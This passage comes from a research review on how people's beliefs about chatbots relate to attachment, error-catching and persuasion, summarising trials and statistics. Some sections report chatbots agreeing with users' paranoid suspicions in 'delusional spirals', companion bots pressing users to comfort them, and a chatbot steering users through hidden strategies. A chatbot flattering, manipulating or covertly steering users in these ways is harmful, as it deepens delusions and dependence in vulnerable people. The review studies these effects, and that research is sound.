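The other method, LASSO, shrinks weak predictors towards zero and drops many of them. The researchers chose the amount of shrinkage by repeatedly fitting the model to nine tenths of the participants and testing its predictions on the rest. The final model kept six predictors and explained 35% of the variance. Four predictors appeared in both models: wanting company, believing that AI has agency (for example, that it can plan), expecting AI to be good for oneself, and worrying less about its effects on society. These four are the best supported,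 although the LASSO model gave wanting company only a small weight. Part of the link between prior beliefs about AI's agency and anthropomorphism also comes from how anthropomorphism was measured, because the scale includes questions about Replika's agency.

People who saw Replika as more human-like also said that it had affected their social lives more. Guingrich and Graziano tested whether anthropomorphism was the mediator between wanting company and this reported impact. Their model divides the total association into an indirect path through anthropomorphism and a direct path:

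indirect = 0.54 × 0.30 ≈ 0.16

total = 0.16 + 0.13 = 0.29

The link from wanting company to anthropomorphism was 0.54, the link from anthropomorphism to impact was 0.30, and the direct link from wanting company to impact was 0.13. A little over half of the total association therefore went through anthropomorphism. This is consistent with people who want company seeing the chatbot as humanlike and then being more affected by it. But the researchers assigned people to Replika, not to a level of anthropomorphism, so people who enjoyed their chats may have rated Replika as both more human and more influential.

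The word games give a reason to suspect something of this kind. Players who saw more human traits in the games also reported a greater social impact, and the link was just as strong (0.31), although seeing human traits in a word game is unlikely to have changed many people. Only the first link set Replika apart, since wanting company did not predict seeing the games as human-like.

The reported impact combined two ratings of how harmful or helpful the activity had been for participants' social lives, so it did not measure dependence either. People who saw Replika as more human-like mostly rated the activity as more helpful. Anthropomorphism made no detectable difference on a separate 18-item scale of social health.

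### Whether use creates the belief

Kirk and colleagues' trial shows that a chatbot's behaviour can change what its users believe about AI. In Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model that is now well out of date, the researchers found a pattern of internal activity that corresponded to seeking a relationship. They made five versions of the model by adding or subtracting different amounts of this pattern. The coldest was formal and distant, while the warmest joked, described feelings and experiences as its own and expressed a personal interest in the user.

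Each of the 2,028 adults in the main trial talked to one randomly assigned version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the relationship-avoiding ones.

| Outcome | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Seeing the AI as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 |
| Thinking that AI seems conscious | +11.0 |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 |
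| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Intending to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Believing that AI really is conscious and has feelings | +4.9 |

A month of short conversations shifted participants' beliefs, but most still thought at the end that AI isn't truly conscious. In a second trial, 1,506 other people had a single conversation and answered questions again a month later. The relationship-seeking versions had no clear effect on their belief in AI consciousness (+0.9 points). Changing this belief may require repeated conversations, or a single conversation may change it for only a few days.

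In these results, the chatbot's behaviour raised both attachment and belief, so the correlations that Fang and colleagues found could arise even if neither influenced the other. Long use may also raise both. In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025), 89 people talked to a commercial chatbot about personal matters for ten minutes a day over five weeks, while 60 others used AI as usual. Attachment scores rose by an average of 61% in the first group and 28% in the second. In the first group, people who came to see the chatbot as more human also became more attached to it (a correlation of 0.43), but both changes happened over the same weeks, so it isn't clear which came first.

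Kirk and colleagues' results suggest that belief in AI consciousness is not the main cause of attachment. If it were, both should have peaked with the same version of the chatbot. Attachment was highest with the moderately relationship-seeking version and lower with the most extreme one, perhaps because its displays of emotion put people off, but belief that AI is really conscious kept rising up to the most extreme version.

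Participants settled within the first week on how much they saw the AI as a friend, but their sadness at the end of conversations kept rising, mainly in the last week, when they were about to lose daily access. Their belief about the AI therefore can't by itself explain the increase in sadness, although it could make people more sensitive to the loss.

To isolate the effect of the belief, researchers would need to change it without changing the chatbot. Banks and Li (2026), in *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, tried this with 46 passers-by at places such as fairs, shops and a museum. Each person read a description of "Jackie", a Replika companion, then talked to it for 15 minutes. Half read that Jackie had a "deep mind and emotion", and half read that it was a program with no mind or emotion.

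People who had read a description of Jackie as having a mind rated it slightly higher as something they could feel in step with and care about. The description made no clear difference to whether they thought Jackie could inspire or improve them. Both groups were sceptical on the whole. Similarly, people who already believed that AI has feelings were more likely to feel in step with Jackie, while those who already believed that AI is intelligent were more likely to hope it could help them improve themselves.

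This is weak evidence that the belief has an effect of its own. The difference between the groups was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04), and the researchers could not clearly confirm that the descriptions had changed what people believed about Jackie. Thinking after 15 minutes that a chatbot might make a good companion is also far from depending on one. But the design suits the question and could answer it with several hundred people, a few weeks of use and a measure of dependence.

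### What the scales measure

These studies all concern attachment or dependence, but they measured quite different things.

| Study | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Distress at separation and feeling of need, from 1 to 5 | Average of 1.45 after one week |
| Kirk and colleagues | Sadness when conversations ended | 6 points higher with relationship-seeking AI |
| Chandra and colleagues | Feeling attached to the AI | Rose more with daily emotional use |
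| Chandra and colleagues | Symptoms such as withdrawal and loss of control | No difference between groups |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Continued the activity after the study | 22% for Replika, 62% for word games |

A person could score high on several of these measures without any distress or loss of other relationships. For example, someone may feel sad when a pleasant conversation ends and then go out to meet friends. In Chandra and colleagues' study, daily emotional use raised attachment but not dependence. By the end, 13 of the 89 daily users and 9 of the 60 others had at least one symptom of dependence, about 15% of each group. People also understood attachment differently. Of the 45 daily users whose attachment had increased, 21 denied having developed an emotional attachment.

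Kirk and colleagues looked for an early sign of dependence using a distinction from addiction research between liking something and wanting it. They classified 23% of participants as wanting the AI more over time while liking it less, but ordinary variation would produce a similar result. By their figures, wanting rose in about 68% of people and liking fell in about 41%. If these changes were independent, about 28% of people (0.68 × 0.41) would show both. The comparison between groups is more informative. They estimate that for every 23 people who used relationship-seeking instead of relationship-avoiding AI, one more showed the pattern. They also found no benefit or harm to participants' emotional or social health from relationship-seeking AI over the month.

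Questionnaires can also miss what people mean by dependence. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly. The 74 who agreed that they were dependent on chatbots mostly disagreed with the statements on existing dependence scales. Their median response to the statement about being "emotionally dependent on AI chatbots" was the lowest possible.

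Milton and colleagues conclude that the scales don't match young people's experience. Participants described dependence as turning to a chatbot constantly, for everything, and letting it do their thinking, and some feared they were losing skills. But only five of the 74 used chatbots for companionship. If emotional dependence means needing a chatbot for comfort or company, the scales may have measured most of them accurately, and the mismatch arises because "dependence" refers to two different problems. Someone who can't start an essay without ChatGPT needs different help from someone who can't sleep without talking to it, and beliefs about the chatbot's feelings are relevant only to the second problem.

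The researchers also warn that many dependence scales adapt the symptoms of drug addiction and can make frequent but harmless use look like an illness. For example, a person who always wants a chatbot to be available may feel the same about a telephone.

Low scores also make the correlation harder to interpret. When the average is 1.45 on a scale that starts at 1, most people report almost no dependence, and a few with high scores can produce most of a correlation. A belief could matter a great deal for a small group and not at all for everyone else, and the published coefficient would still look small.

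### Attachment to a known machine

Some people have long argued that what users say they believe about a machine has little influence on how they treat it. They can point to the appeal of ELIZA in the 1960s. In the 1990s, researchers developed the "computers are social actors" theory, according to which people apply social rules such as politeness to computers without thinking, even if they would deny that a computer has a mind. On this view, fluent and friendly language triggers the social response directly, and correcting the user's beliefs will not stop it.

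In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) argue that knowing a chatbot is a computer system may not be enough to stop people from responding to it as if it had a human-like mind. They compare this to seeing a face in a cloud, which a person can keep doing even while knowing that the cloud has no face.

A result from Fang and colleagues' trial fits this view. The researchers randomly assigned participants a male-sounding or female-sounding voice, and those who got a voice of the opposite gender to their own ended up more dependent (0.16) and lonelier (0.17). The pitch of a synthetic voice gives no information about whether ChatGPT has feelings, so beliefs about its mind are unlikely to explain the result. But this was one of many exploratory comparisons and needs repeating.

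Other results suggest that social responses are less automatic than the theory implies. At the end of Kirk and colleagues' trial, participants could choose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% did. After a single conversation, the odds were about half as high, which corresponds to roughly 28% of participants. Some of the goodbyes may therefore have been politeness, but repeated use seems to have made them more common. Guingrich and Graziano describe an earlier study by Croes and Antheunis (2021), in which 118 people had seven short conversations with the chatbot Mitsuku over three weeks. Participants liked it less and confided in it less over time, and did not come to see it as a friend. If human-like language were enough to produce a social bond, they should have formed one. But Mitsuku was much worse at conversation than current chatbots, so the result may show only that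 the language has to be good.

Interviews describe many people who feel attached to a chatbot even though they know what it is. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a participant felt sad about "venting to an AI because it feels like I have no one else". Knowing it was an AI seems to have added to the participant's distress. Users interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) said their companions often expressed needs, which made the users feel responsible for the companions' well-being. One woman's companion constantly asked her to reassure him of her love, and she did. When another user complained of being tired of studying, the companion turned the conversation to its own needs, and the user ended up comforting it.

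It is hard to say what these people believed. Someone who comforts a chatbot may think it suffers, may be playing along, or may feel an urge they would call silly if asked. People cry over film characters without thinking the characters exist. Banks and Li point out that people sometimes act as if a machine has a mind but deny it when asked directly. A questionnaire on consciousness could therefore miss the belief that matters. But if researchers inferred that belief from the attachment alone, they could not use it to explain the attachment. They would need separate evidence of the belief, such as whether people hesitate to delete a companion they have used for only a few minutes.

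Learning how a chatbot works changes how some users feel about it. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026), 22 adults talked for a month to "Day", a companion chatbot that followed hidden conversational strategies. One participant said that Day "has a mind of its own". The researchers then showed participants the instructions behind Day's behaviour and the profiles it had built of them. Some felt more in control, while others felt disenchanted. The disenchanted participants had presumably known all along that Day was a program. They learned how it had steered them, which concerns its purposes rather than its consciousness.

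### Delusional spirals

A few users have developed delusions during long conversations with chatbots. Some reports call these episodes delusional spirals, because the user's belief and the chatbot's agreement seem to strengthen each other. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) cites press reports of delusional thinking, suicide and attempted homicide linked to chatbot use. Two of the researchers have also seen similar patterns in UK mental health clinics, in people with emerging psychosis or mania.

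They propose that the spiral starts when a user mentions a suspicion, for example that colleagues are plotting against them. The chatbot tends to agree, because companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of replies and people tend to rate agreement highly. The user then becomes more certain and writes more emphatically, and the chatbot's next reply builds on a conversation in which the suspicion already looks established. Beliefs about the chatbot can grow in the same way. A user who asks whether it truly understands them may receive more and more encouragement to think so.

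On this account, believing that the chatbot is sentient is one product of the spiral and possibly also a cause. The belief may make the user confide in the chatbot more and doubt it less, but it may also appear late, along with the other delusions. Dohnány and colleagues think that a sense of personal connection to the chatbot is a key factor in the reported cases. They acknowledge that there is little direct evidence that seeing a chatbot as human-like makes people more open to it changing their beliefs.

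To test part of the mechanism, the researchers had one copy of GPT-4o-mini play a worker with some degree of paranoia and another copy play the chatbot. Across 300 conversations of ten turns each, more paranoid messages from either side led to more paranoid replies from the other. This supports the idea that a chatbot can become more paranoid along with a user. It is weak evidence about real users, because a model imitating a frightened person may not change its mind as a frightened person would. The researchers had also instructed the chatbot to adopt one of six manners, some of which encouraged paranoia.

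The published cases can't show how much a belief in sentience adds to the risk, even if most of them include it. Suppose that 80% of people in reported cases thought their chatbot was sentient. If only 20% of comparable users think so, the odds of a spiral are 16 times higher among believers:

(0.80 / 0.20) / (0.20 / 0.80) = 16

But the right comparison is with people who talk to chatbots for hours every day about personal matters. If 80% of them also think their chatbot is sentient, the ratio is 1 and the belief makes no difference. Collections of cases don't include such a group.

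The way cases come to light also distorts the evidence. A man who thinks he has awakened a conscious machine makes a better newspaper story than one who has become convinced, with a chatbot's help, that his tax records are false. If only half of all cases involved belief in sentience, but journalists were four times as likely to report those, the belief would appear in 80% of published cases. People who volunteer their stories or chat logs are also unrepresentative, because they have usually recovered enough to see the episode as a mistake or have relatives who saw it as one.

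Illness could also cause both the belief and the spiral. Dohnány and colleagues note that people with psychosis tend to form confident beliefs on little evidence. A person in that state may decide that a chatbot is alive as readily as they would decide that the neighbours are spies, and correcting their belief about the chatbot might not affect the illness.

Chat logs could help separate these possibilities if they covered the weeks before the delusion began and researchers compared them with the logs of equally heavy users who stayed well. If a user first calls the chatbot conscious six weeks into the delusion, that belief can't have led them into it.

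## Explaining how the model works, and whether users then catch its errors

Most of the studies above compared people who already held different beliefs. Teaching people how a chatbot works changes what they believe, so it is a better test of whether the belief matters. It is also a popular remedy. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend teaching users how AI systems work, what they can do and where they fail, so that users can better decide when to rely on them.

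Explaining how a chatbot works won't necessarily help users catch its errors. A user who learns that a chatbot writes a likely continuation of the text learns that any answer could be false, but not which ones are. The explanation could still help by making users read more carefully. It could also make them less careful, if people who feel they understand a tool see less need to watch it.

### A writing assistant with planted errors

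Rismani and colleagues tested this with 48 people who knew little about AI writing assistants. Each had 15 minutes, or 20 on request, to write a cover letter for a customer service job. The assistant, CoAuthor, ran on a version of GPT-3.5, which is now far out of date. When a participant pressed Tab, CoAuthor offered up to five ways to continue the text. The researchers had the model rewrite two of these suggestions to include one spelling or grammatical error each. They chose these errors because people mostly agree on what counts as one and can easily fix them.

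Half of the participants first watched a four-minute video on how to use CoAuthor. The other half watched a nine-minute video that gave the same instructions and also explained that a language model writes a list of likely continuations, which the software filters before showing it. The group that watched the longer video accepted more faulty suggestions and wrote letters with more errors, the opposite of what Rismani and colleagues had predicted.

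| | Learned how to use it | Also learned how it works |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers to three questions on how it works | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Share of accepted suggestions that were faulty | 15% | 23% |
| Faulty suggestions accepted per 300 words | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Errors in the final letter per 300 words | 4.8 | about 7 |
| Ease of use, from 1 to 5 | 3.9 | 4.4 |

The researchers counted each correction suggested by Grammarly, a spelling and grammar checker, as an error in the final letter. They report the difference between the groups as 0.67 standard deviations. The figure of 7 is based on the assumption that the letters varied equally in both groups.

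Two in five suggestions were faulty, so participants choosing at random would have had errors in 40% of those they accepted. Both groups did better than that. The first group accepted a suggestion after 65% of its requests and the second after 69%, so a greater willingness to accept suggestions does not by itself explain the second group's extra errors. Multiplying these averages gives a rough estimate that, per 100 requests, the first group would accept about 10 faulty suggestions and 56 clean ones, and the second about 15 faulty and 53 clean. The second group, who understood CoAuthor better, were somewhat worse at telling faulty suggestions from clean ones. They also deleted no more of the text they had accepted than the first group did.

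### How firm the result is

With 24 people in each group, the difference in letter errors could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 1.2 standard deviations. The published test was one-sided, which makes sense only for a difference in the predicted direction. A two-sided test on the same figures gives a p-value of about 0.025, so the difference is still narrowly significant.

The results on faulty suggestions are weaker. Rismani and colleagues added these analyses to explain the errors in the letters and did not correct for multiple comparisons. The difference in faulty suggestions per word was significant (p = 0.015), but the difference in the share of accepted suggestions that were faulty was not (p = 0.08).

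The first group also had more native English speakers, 16 of 24 compared with ten in the second group. When the researchers included native language in the analysis, neither difference in faulty suggestions was significant (p = 0.07 and 0.13). They did not report the same analysis for errors in the final letters, where native language could matter more because participants typed about 60% of the text themselves and their own mistakes also counted.

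A pilot study with eight people had suggested the opposite. Faulty suggestions made up 22% of those accepted by people who learned only how to use CoAuthor, and 11% of those accepted by people who also learned how it works. Eight people are far too few to refute the main result, but the difference shows how easily results from small samples can vary. Rismani and colleagues based the main study's sample size on the pilot's large effect, so the main study could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations or more.

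The extra errors did not make the letters noticeably worse overall. Two of the researchers rated the letters for relevance, flow and tone, and found no significant differences between the groups. For these reasons, the experiment is better evidence that the explanation did not protect users much than that it did harm.

### Overtrust and its rivals

Rismani and colleagues suggest that the explanation may have led to overtrust, with people who understood CoAuthor thinking it more competent and relying on it too much. The second group found it easier to use, but the difference was not significant after a correction for five comparisons. One member of that group felt able to "either use the suggestions effectively or dismiss them if they are bad".

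The evidence for overtrust is thin, however. All participants noticed errors in some suggestions, and both groups disagreed that the suggestions were error-free, averaging 1.7 and 2.1 on a five-point scale. Few people can have thought that CoAuthor's grammar was reliable. The survey also had no question about trust.

The longer video may have tired people. Five of the 24 who watched it failed a true-or-false question on whether CoAuthor uses AI, which everyone in the other group got right. The researchers think these five misread the question, because in interviews everyone knew CoAuthor was an AI system. But misreading such a simple question could itself be a sign of tiredness. A control video of the same length on an unrelated subject would have tested this.

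The second group may also have paid more attention to content than to spelling, which would make errors such as wrong verb endings easy to miss. Its members tended to give CoAuthor slightly fuller instructions, such as asking it to include particular jobs they had held.

Another possibility is that one fact misled them. The longer video had its largest effect on whether people knew that the software filters suggestions before showing them, which 79% of the second group got right, compared with 21% of the first. On whether CoAuthor writes likely continuations, the fact most relevant to its reliability, the figures were 92% and 75%, a difference that could be due to chance. The filter removed only duplicates and blocked content, but someone who hears that suggestions are filtered could reasonably assume that the bad ones have been removed. If this was the cause, the lesson would be to leave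 out reassuring details, or to explain what they don't cover, rather than to stop explaining how systems work.

Older research had already shown that understanding a system is different from catching its errors. Rismani and colleagues describe a study by Kulesza and others in which people who learned how a music recommender worked formed more accurate mental models and were more satisfied with its recommendations, but satisfaction doesn't show that people notice mistakes. Other studies of predictive algorithms found that persuasive explanations could lead people to rely too much on the predictions, because a reason can make a wrong prediction look sound. Bansal and others concluded that explanations should aim to inform people rather than persuade them. Kim and colleagues found the same problem with the explanations that chatbots attach to individual answers.

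### Machines, tools and companions

In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, Chen and colleagues compared three videos that presented LLMs as machines, tools or companions. The videos were similar in length, each under five minutes, and had the same narrator and a section on how LLMs learn from text. The machine video also explained that an LLM predicts the next word by using clues in the text to give every possible word a probability, then picking one of the most probable. The tool video listed uses and gave tips. The companion video compared an LLM to "a close friend who truly cares about you". A fourth group watched no video.

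In the first experiment, 470 US adults with little technical knowledge rated from 1 to 7 how much LLMs had each of 40 mental capacities. Compared with no video, the companion video raised the ratings, but the machine video did not lower them. Hearing that a model only predicts the next word apparently did not persuade people that it has less of a mind.

People who watched the machine video were more confident that they could get an LLM to do what they wanted (5.2, compared with 4.7 without a video) and felt more positive about LLMs in general (5.0, compared with 4.5). People who watched any of the three videos were also more confident in their ratings of mental capacities than people who watched none. As with CoAuthor, a short explanation seems to make people feel more competent, whether or not it teaches them anything that helps them catch errors.

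The second experiment, with 604 people, measured reliance using the eight factual questions and the fictitious LLM Theta described earlier. Agreement with Theta ranged only from 74% to 77% across the four groups, so no video changed overall reliance. However, half of Theta's right answers and half of its wrong ones contradicted themselves, and the machine video did make a difference for those answers.

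| Agreement with Theta | Consistent answers | Self-contradictory answers |
|---|---|---|
| All participants | 85% | 62% |
| After the machine video | 87% | 57% |

Self-contradiction lowered agreement by 23 percentage points across all participants and by 30 points among those who watched the machine video. The extra drop is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.004), and the researchers had planned the analysis in advance. The video's script never mentions errors, so viewers may have inferred that a program choosing words by probability can contradict itself. Chen and colleagues suggest that presenting LLMs as machines might help people stay vigilant.

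### Noticing a contradiction and noticing an error

In this experiment, greater vigilance could not be expected to help people find wrong answers. One question asked whether it is possible to scuba dive at Port Royal, a sunken city off Jamaica. In one version, Theta's answer was that it is possible, followed by claims that the government had completely banned it and that licensed companies run dives there. The contradiction is obvious, but Theta's answer was right, so a participant who rejected it because of the contradiction would have got the question wrong.

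Each question had two possible answers, so rejecting a wrong answer meant choosing the right one. Theta was wrong half the time, which gives a simple relationship between accuracy and discernment:

accuracy = (1 + discernment) / 2

Participants got 45.1% of questions right when Theta's answer was consistent and 44.9% when it contradicted itself, so their discernment was about −0.10 in both cases. They spent 20 seconds longer on each self-contradictory answer and rejected many more of them, but they rejected right answers as readily as wrong ones.

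Viewers of the machine video agreed with about 57 of every 100 self-contradictory answers, compared with about 64 in the other three groups. If they were no better than the others at telling right answers from wrong ones, half of the seven extra answers they rejected would have been right.

A warning sign helps only to the extent that it is more common in wrong answers than in right ones. Bayes' rule shows how much:

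odds of error after seeing the sign = odds before × P(sign | wrong) / P(sign | right)

Chen and colleagues made contradictions equally common in right and wrong answers, so a contradiction didn't help users tell whether an answer was wrong. In ordinary use it probably does help, because at least one of two contradictory statements must be false. Suppose that a chatbot gets 20% of its answers wrong, and that 15% of its wrong answers and 3% of its right ones contain a contradiction. A contradiction would then raise the probability that an answer is wrong from 20% to 56%. A user would be wise to check such an answer, but not to assume that the opposite is true.

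But in this example, 85% of the wrong answers contain no contradiction, so a user who looks only for contradictions will miss all of these errors. The experiment provides no evidence that the machine video helped people catch them, since its viewers agreed with consistent answers at least as often as everyone else did.

### Showing several answers at once

Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Most chatbots show only one answer, and users may therefore think it is the only one the model would give. Showing several answers would reveal the randomness without an explanation of probability.

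Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, tested the effect of showing people several answers from the same model. The 19 participants, almost all graduate students, each considered one question with the help of a single GPT-4 answer, ten answers, and another ten with similar sentences highlighted, in varying order. The number of answers made no significant difference to how much participants trusted the model, how human it seemed or how hard the task felt. However, a study this small could detect only a large effect, and most participants had little tendency to see human traits in objects to begin with.

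The effect might be small even in a larger study, because interviewees drew opposite conclusions from seeing the model give varying answers. One participant, who saw conflicting solutions to a logic puzzle, decided that the model "has no idea what it's talking about". Another, who saw different answers about who invented the light bulb, thought the model was "really knowledgeable". A third rated it as very lifelike because its answers differed.

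Agreement between answers could also mislead people. One participant said they wouldn't check Google if the main answer were always the same. Another thought the consistency might mean that the model was drawing on a reliable database. Showing ten answers should have corrected this misconception about the model, but encouraged it in at least one person.

The logic puzzle shows why it is risky to rely on agreement among a model's answers. Keira and Clarissa each have a brother, and Olive has a sister. Keira is the oldest child in her family, and the other two are the youngest in theirs. Who has an elder brother? The answer is Clarissa, but eight of the ten GPT-4 answers that Swoopes and colleagues reproduce begin by naming Keira, so a user who went with the majority would have been wrong.

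Repeating a question exposes random errors much better than systematic ones. Suppose a model has only two possible answers to a question and gives the right one 80% of the time. If a user asks twice and the answers are independent, the two answers will differ in 32% of cases and both be wrong in only 4%. If the model has instead learned a common misconception and is right only 10% of the time, both answers will be wrong in 81% of cases. The user will then see two matching answers and may become more confident in the mistake.

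A larger experiment, *One vs. Many* (Lee, Son and colleagues, 2024), had more encouraging results. It gave 252 people one, two or three AI-written passages on which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Some passages correctly named the United Kingdom, and others named Germany. People who read conflicting passages rated the AI as less capable and did better on questions about what they had read. The benefit was largest with two passages, so a third may not be worth the extra reading.

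Conflicting passages may have made people read more closely, which would help them notice errors. However, the experiment measured how well people understood the passages, not whether they would have acted on a wrong answer. It also guaranteed that some people would see a conflict, whereas in a preliminary study of 60 pairs of ChatGPT answers, the most common difference was in wording alone.

### Short lessons on language models

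Researchers made the videos about CoAuthor and LLMs in the course of studying mental models. Others have designed lessons specifically to make people better users, but few have measured whether people accept fewer wrong answers afterward. *Train Yourself as an LLM*, for example, taught people by having them role-play model training, but it measured persuasion instead.

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, randomly assigned 36 Estonian students in their last year of school to read one of two texts. One gave only general information about ChatGPT. The other also explained next-word prediction, described ChatGPT's limitations with screenshots of its mistakes, and gave advice on using it. The students then solved eight maths puzzles, each with a real ChatGPT recommendation that they could accept or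 reject. Four recommendations were wrong.

| | General text | Full lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 56% | 49% |
| Right recommendations rejected | 19% | 37% |
| Discernment | 0.25 | 0.14 |

The lesson increased the rejection of right answers (p = 0.025), but the fall in over-reliance could be due to chance. This pattern fits users becoming more suspicious without becoming more discerning, although the study is too small to show that discernment fell. It is also too small to justify its title, because the figures are compatible with both a 27-percentage-point fall in over-reliance and a 13-point rise.

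The students who read the full lesson felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but not significantly better informed about its limitations, even though the lesson covered them. They spent about four minutes on average reading it. They may have learned the easier parts and missed the part about limitations, which mattered most for the puzzles.

Even when students rejected a wrong recommendation, they usually didn't find the right answer. They found it in only 22 of 69 cases, or 32%, and guessing among the four options would have produced 25%. A lesson on AI doesn't teach the mathematics that students need to correct a wrong answer.

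*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) tested a longer and more practical lesson in a French middle school. Students aged 13 to 15 attended a two-hour workshop on how LLMs generate text and why that text can be wrong. They also practised in small groups, starting with a goal and a draft request to the model. They predicted whether the request would produce a good answer, tried it, judged the result and revised the request if necessary.

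Two days later, 76 of these students and 40 who had not attended the workshop used an LLM to solve six science problems. Each problem came with a suggested request. The students were not told that half of the requests left out important information and so tended to produce incomplete or generic answers.

| | No workshop | Workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Used the suggested request when it was poor | 67% | 52% |
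| Used the suggested request when it was good | 79% | 74% |
| Asked a follow-up question after using a poor request | 28% | 59% |
| Final score out of 20 | 10.3 | 11.4 |

The workshop students became more selective, not just more suspicious. They used fewer of the poor requests, while the small drop in their use of good requests could be due to chance. They also distinguished better between answers to good and poor requests when judging whether the model's answer was correct. Students without the workshop scored about 4 points lower when they replaced a good request with their own than when they kept it. The workshop students' scores showed no such difference.

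This is the most promising result of any of the lessons, but Clerc and colleagues had to assign whole classes by timetable rather than students at random, so one group may have been better at science from the start. Another 27 students attended the workshop but missed the test. The outcome also differs from what most other studies measure as over-reliance. The weak answers came from vague requests, and a follow-up question to the same model could often improve them. The study did not test whether students would check a confident, false answer against another source.

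Neither the students' questionnaire answers about AI nor those about their own thinking habits predicted how they used the LLM or how well they scored. The answers also barely changed, so a school that evaluated such a workshop with a questionnaire could easily have missed its effect.

### What an explanation needs to contain

Explanations of how models work in general have the weakest evidence of helping users catch errors. The CoAuthor video did not reduce the number of errors people accepted, and the machine video only made people less willing to accept contradictions. Knowing that a model predicts words may be a useful foundation, but users can't work out from that alone which answers to doubt.

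Telling users about known types of failure should help them catch more errors, because it can identify answers that are more likely than average to be wrong. Puppart and Aru cite an experiment by Chiang and Yin (2021) in which a short text reduced over-reliance by warning people that an AI performed worse on data unlike its training data. They also cite Morrill and Noetel (2023), who found that a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and the rejection of good advice. Both experiments used simulated AI systems, which are easier to describe accurately than a chatbot that millions of people use for different purposes.

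The lesson also has to cover the kind of error that users will meet in the task. A student who has learned that ChatGPT invents facts may be no better at spotting a faulty step in a maths puzzle. Lists of failures also go out of date. Rismani and colleagues point out that frequent updates can make a once-accurate mental model wrong. They prefer reminders and signs of uncertainty during use to a single lesson at the start. Ibrahim and colleagues propose plain summaries of how well a system performs, since few people know what a score of 85% on a technical benchmark means for their own questions.

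Learners who practise with feedback find out whether their judgement was right. A student who predicts that a request will work and then sees a useless answer learns about both the model and how reliable their own predictions are. The French workshop included such practice and produced the clearest improvement. But it also taught how the model works and how it commonly fails, so the practice may not account for all of the improvement.

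*Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) found that telling people what values an AI might hold made them rely on it less when writing. Knowing an AI's values is different from knowing how it produces a sentence, but it can give a writer a reason to question what a suggestion says. Whether relying on the AI less is an improvement depends on the quality of its suggestions, which can be good whatever its values are.

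To find out which kind of teaching works, researchers could randomly assign students to equally long lessons on how the model works, on its known failures or on practice with feedback, and test them weeks later with a mixture of right and wrong chatbot answers. If over-reliance varied as much between students as it did in Puppart and Aru's study in Estonia, reliably detecting a difference of 10 percentage points between two lessons would take about 130 students per group, around seven times as many as that study had.

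## Training and warnings against persuasion by chatbots

Teaching users that a chatbot predicts words tells them that its answers may be wrong, but not that someone may have instructed it to change their minds. Beliefs about a chatbot's motives may therefore matter more for persuasion than beliefs about how it works, and many people seem to think it has no motives. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026), a research agenda for chatbot design, cites evidence that people see chatbots as less biased and less intent on persuading than human sources, and so resist them less. Researchers have tried to correct this belief with interventions ranging from a short label to a 15-minute game.

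### From noticing a motive to arguing back

The simplest method is forewarning, or telling people in advance that someone will try to persuade them. According to persuasion knowledge theory, people resist persuasion only once they recognise it, so a warning should help most when the motive is hidden. It would add little before a television advertisement, whose purpose is obvious.

Once people suspect a motive, they can discount whatever the speaker says, or argue back by looking for flaws and recalling facts on the other side. Discounting takes little effort but treats good and bad arguments alike. Arguing back gives people a chance to discover that an argument is sound, although someone who argues only to defend an existing opinion may reject it anyway.

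Inoculation combines a warning with practice. The psychologist William McGuire proposed in 1961 that people could build up resistance to persuasion much as a vaccine builds up resistance to disease. They first learn that their view is open to attack, then practise answering a weak version of the attack. For example, a voter might see how a campaign can mislead by quoting only the worst year in a series of crime figures, and so be ready for the trick later.

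Komissarov (2026), in *From Diagnosis to Inoculation*, describes how researchers have used McGuire's inoculation theory against misinformation. In one experiment, about 5.4 million YouTube users saw 90-second videos on manipulation techniques, and viewers became better at identifying manipulative content. In the game *Bad News*, players produce misinformation themselves. Komissarov argues that students who have been fooled by a chatbot will resist its mistakes better than students who have only been told that it makes mistakes. This is a reasonable prediction from the theory, but Komissarov supports it with informal observations from teaching and acknowledges that nobody has tested it for AI.

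### Labels that say "AI"

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure users know that they are talking to an AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested whether telling users this makes a chatbot less persuasive. In the week before the rule took effect, 1,500 UK adults talked to a chatbot based on GPT-5.6, which used facts and evidence to argue for one of 60 policies. The chatbot moved their attitudes by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label, and by 13.1 points with a prominent label before and during the conversation. The experiment was large enough to rule out a label effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction.

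The label probably failed because it gave people no new information. At least 98% of participants in every group knew they had talked to an AI chatbot. In the group without a label, 30% even remembered seeing one.

That explanation works less well for written messages, whose author is harder to guess. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave people messages about public policies and varied whether a label named an AI or a human as the author. The messages moved people's views by an average of 9.7 points. Nearly 95% of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels made no significant difference to their attitudes or to how accurate they thought the message was.

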